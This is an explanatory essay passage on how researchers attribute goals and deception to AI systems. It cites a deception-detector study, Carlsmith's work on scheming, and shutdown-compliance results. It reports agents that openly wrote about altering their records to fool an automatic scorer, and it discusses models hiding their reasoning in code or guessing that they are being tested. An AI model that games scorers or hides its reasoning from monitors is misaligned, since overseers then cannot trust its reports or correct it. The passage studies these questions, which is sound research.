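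The choice between explanations of a system's goals matters when they predict different behaviour in situations the system may face. Whether an agent looks for the coin or for the wall matters to its owner, because the two explanations predict different behaviour once somebody moves the coin. But two accounts of how the agent recognises the coin may be equally useful to the owner.

### Why animals are easier

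Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why it is harder to attribute goals to language models than to animals. An observer who knows two of the three things in the list below can often infer the third:

- what an agent believes
- what it wants
- what it does

An observer can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate. So if a hungry dog ignores a covered bowl of food, it probably doesn't know the food is there. With a language model, the observer knows only what it does, and researchers still disagree about what goals it has, if any.

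A model's beliefs also depend heavily on the prompt. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen and was hard to convince otherwise. They think the prompt may really have changed its belief. But when Gemini played a Secret Service agent who lies to the president, it added stage directions as if writing fiction. In similar scenarios, it almost always dropped the role when asked to stop.

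This is a problem for tests that change the situation. Moving the coin doesn't change the rest of the game, whereas a new prompt may change what a model believes or lead it to role-play. The model may also suspect that it is being tested. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would probably write the prompts in a common honesty test, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would.

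People often catch a liar by noticing that her actions contradict her words. A model that only chats has no actions apart from its words, so if it contradicts itself, nothing in its behaviour shows which statement it believes. Agents that use tools, like those in the Hugging Face attack, also take actions that observers can compare with what the agents say.

The most direct evidence of a motive is often the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Smith and colleagues accept a clearly stated plan to deceive as good evidence of deception. In 2025 they thought models still needed written reasoning to carry out complicated deception. But they note that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, so the absence of a stated motive is weaker evidence that the model had none. Future models may do more without written reasoning, or may write it in a code that people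 cannot read.

The Hugging Face records suggest that written reasoning could still be revealing in 2026. Agents wrote openly about altering their records to fool the automatic scorer, and they seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning. METR notes that OpenAI tries not to train models on that reasoning. Such training could teach a model to hide its motives. Every reason METR saw the agents give for altering the records was about fooling the scorer, not people. That is some evidence that the agents were not trying to deceive people, but it would be much weaker if they expected people to read what they wrote.

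### Systems without a single goal

An AI system may also have no single, distinct goal for these tests to find. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). A clean system has a distinct goal and a general ability to plan, which could serve a different goal equally well. A messy one has a tangle of habits, rules of thumb and partial goals that often work together but sometimes conflict. People seem to be messy in this sense, yet they still pursue goals.

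The CoinRun agent's critic gave the highest values to positions just before the end wall, but its actor went straight through the wall whenever it could. "Go right" therefore describes what the agent did, but not what its critic rated highly. The language model in the grids usually headed for the goal square but sometimes moved toward a useless key. It may have no single goal that explains both behaviors, beyond a tendency to approach each target with a certain strength.

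The shutdown results are also consistent with this view. A model could have tendencies to finish its task, to obey and perhaps to keep running, with strengths that depend on the wording and position of the instructions. Rewording an instruction would then change their relative strengths, and a model that complied could still have all of them.

A mixture of tendencies can explain almost any result after the fact. To test such an explanation, researchers would have to measure the strength of each tendency first and then predict the result in a new case. For example, they could measure how often the model in the grids goes for a useless key when the detour is two or four squares, predict how often it will do so when the detour is six, and then run the test.
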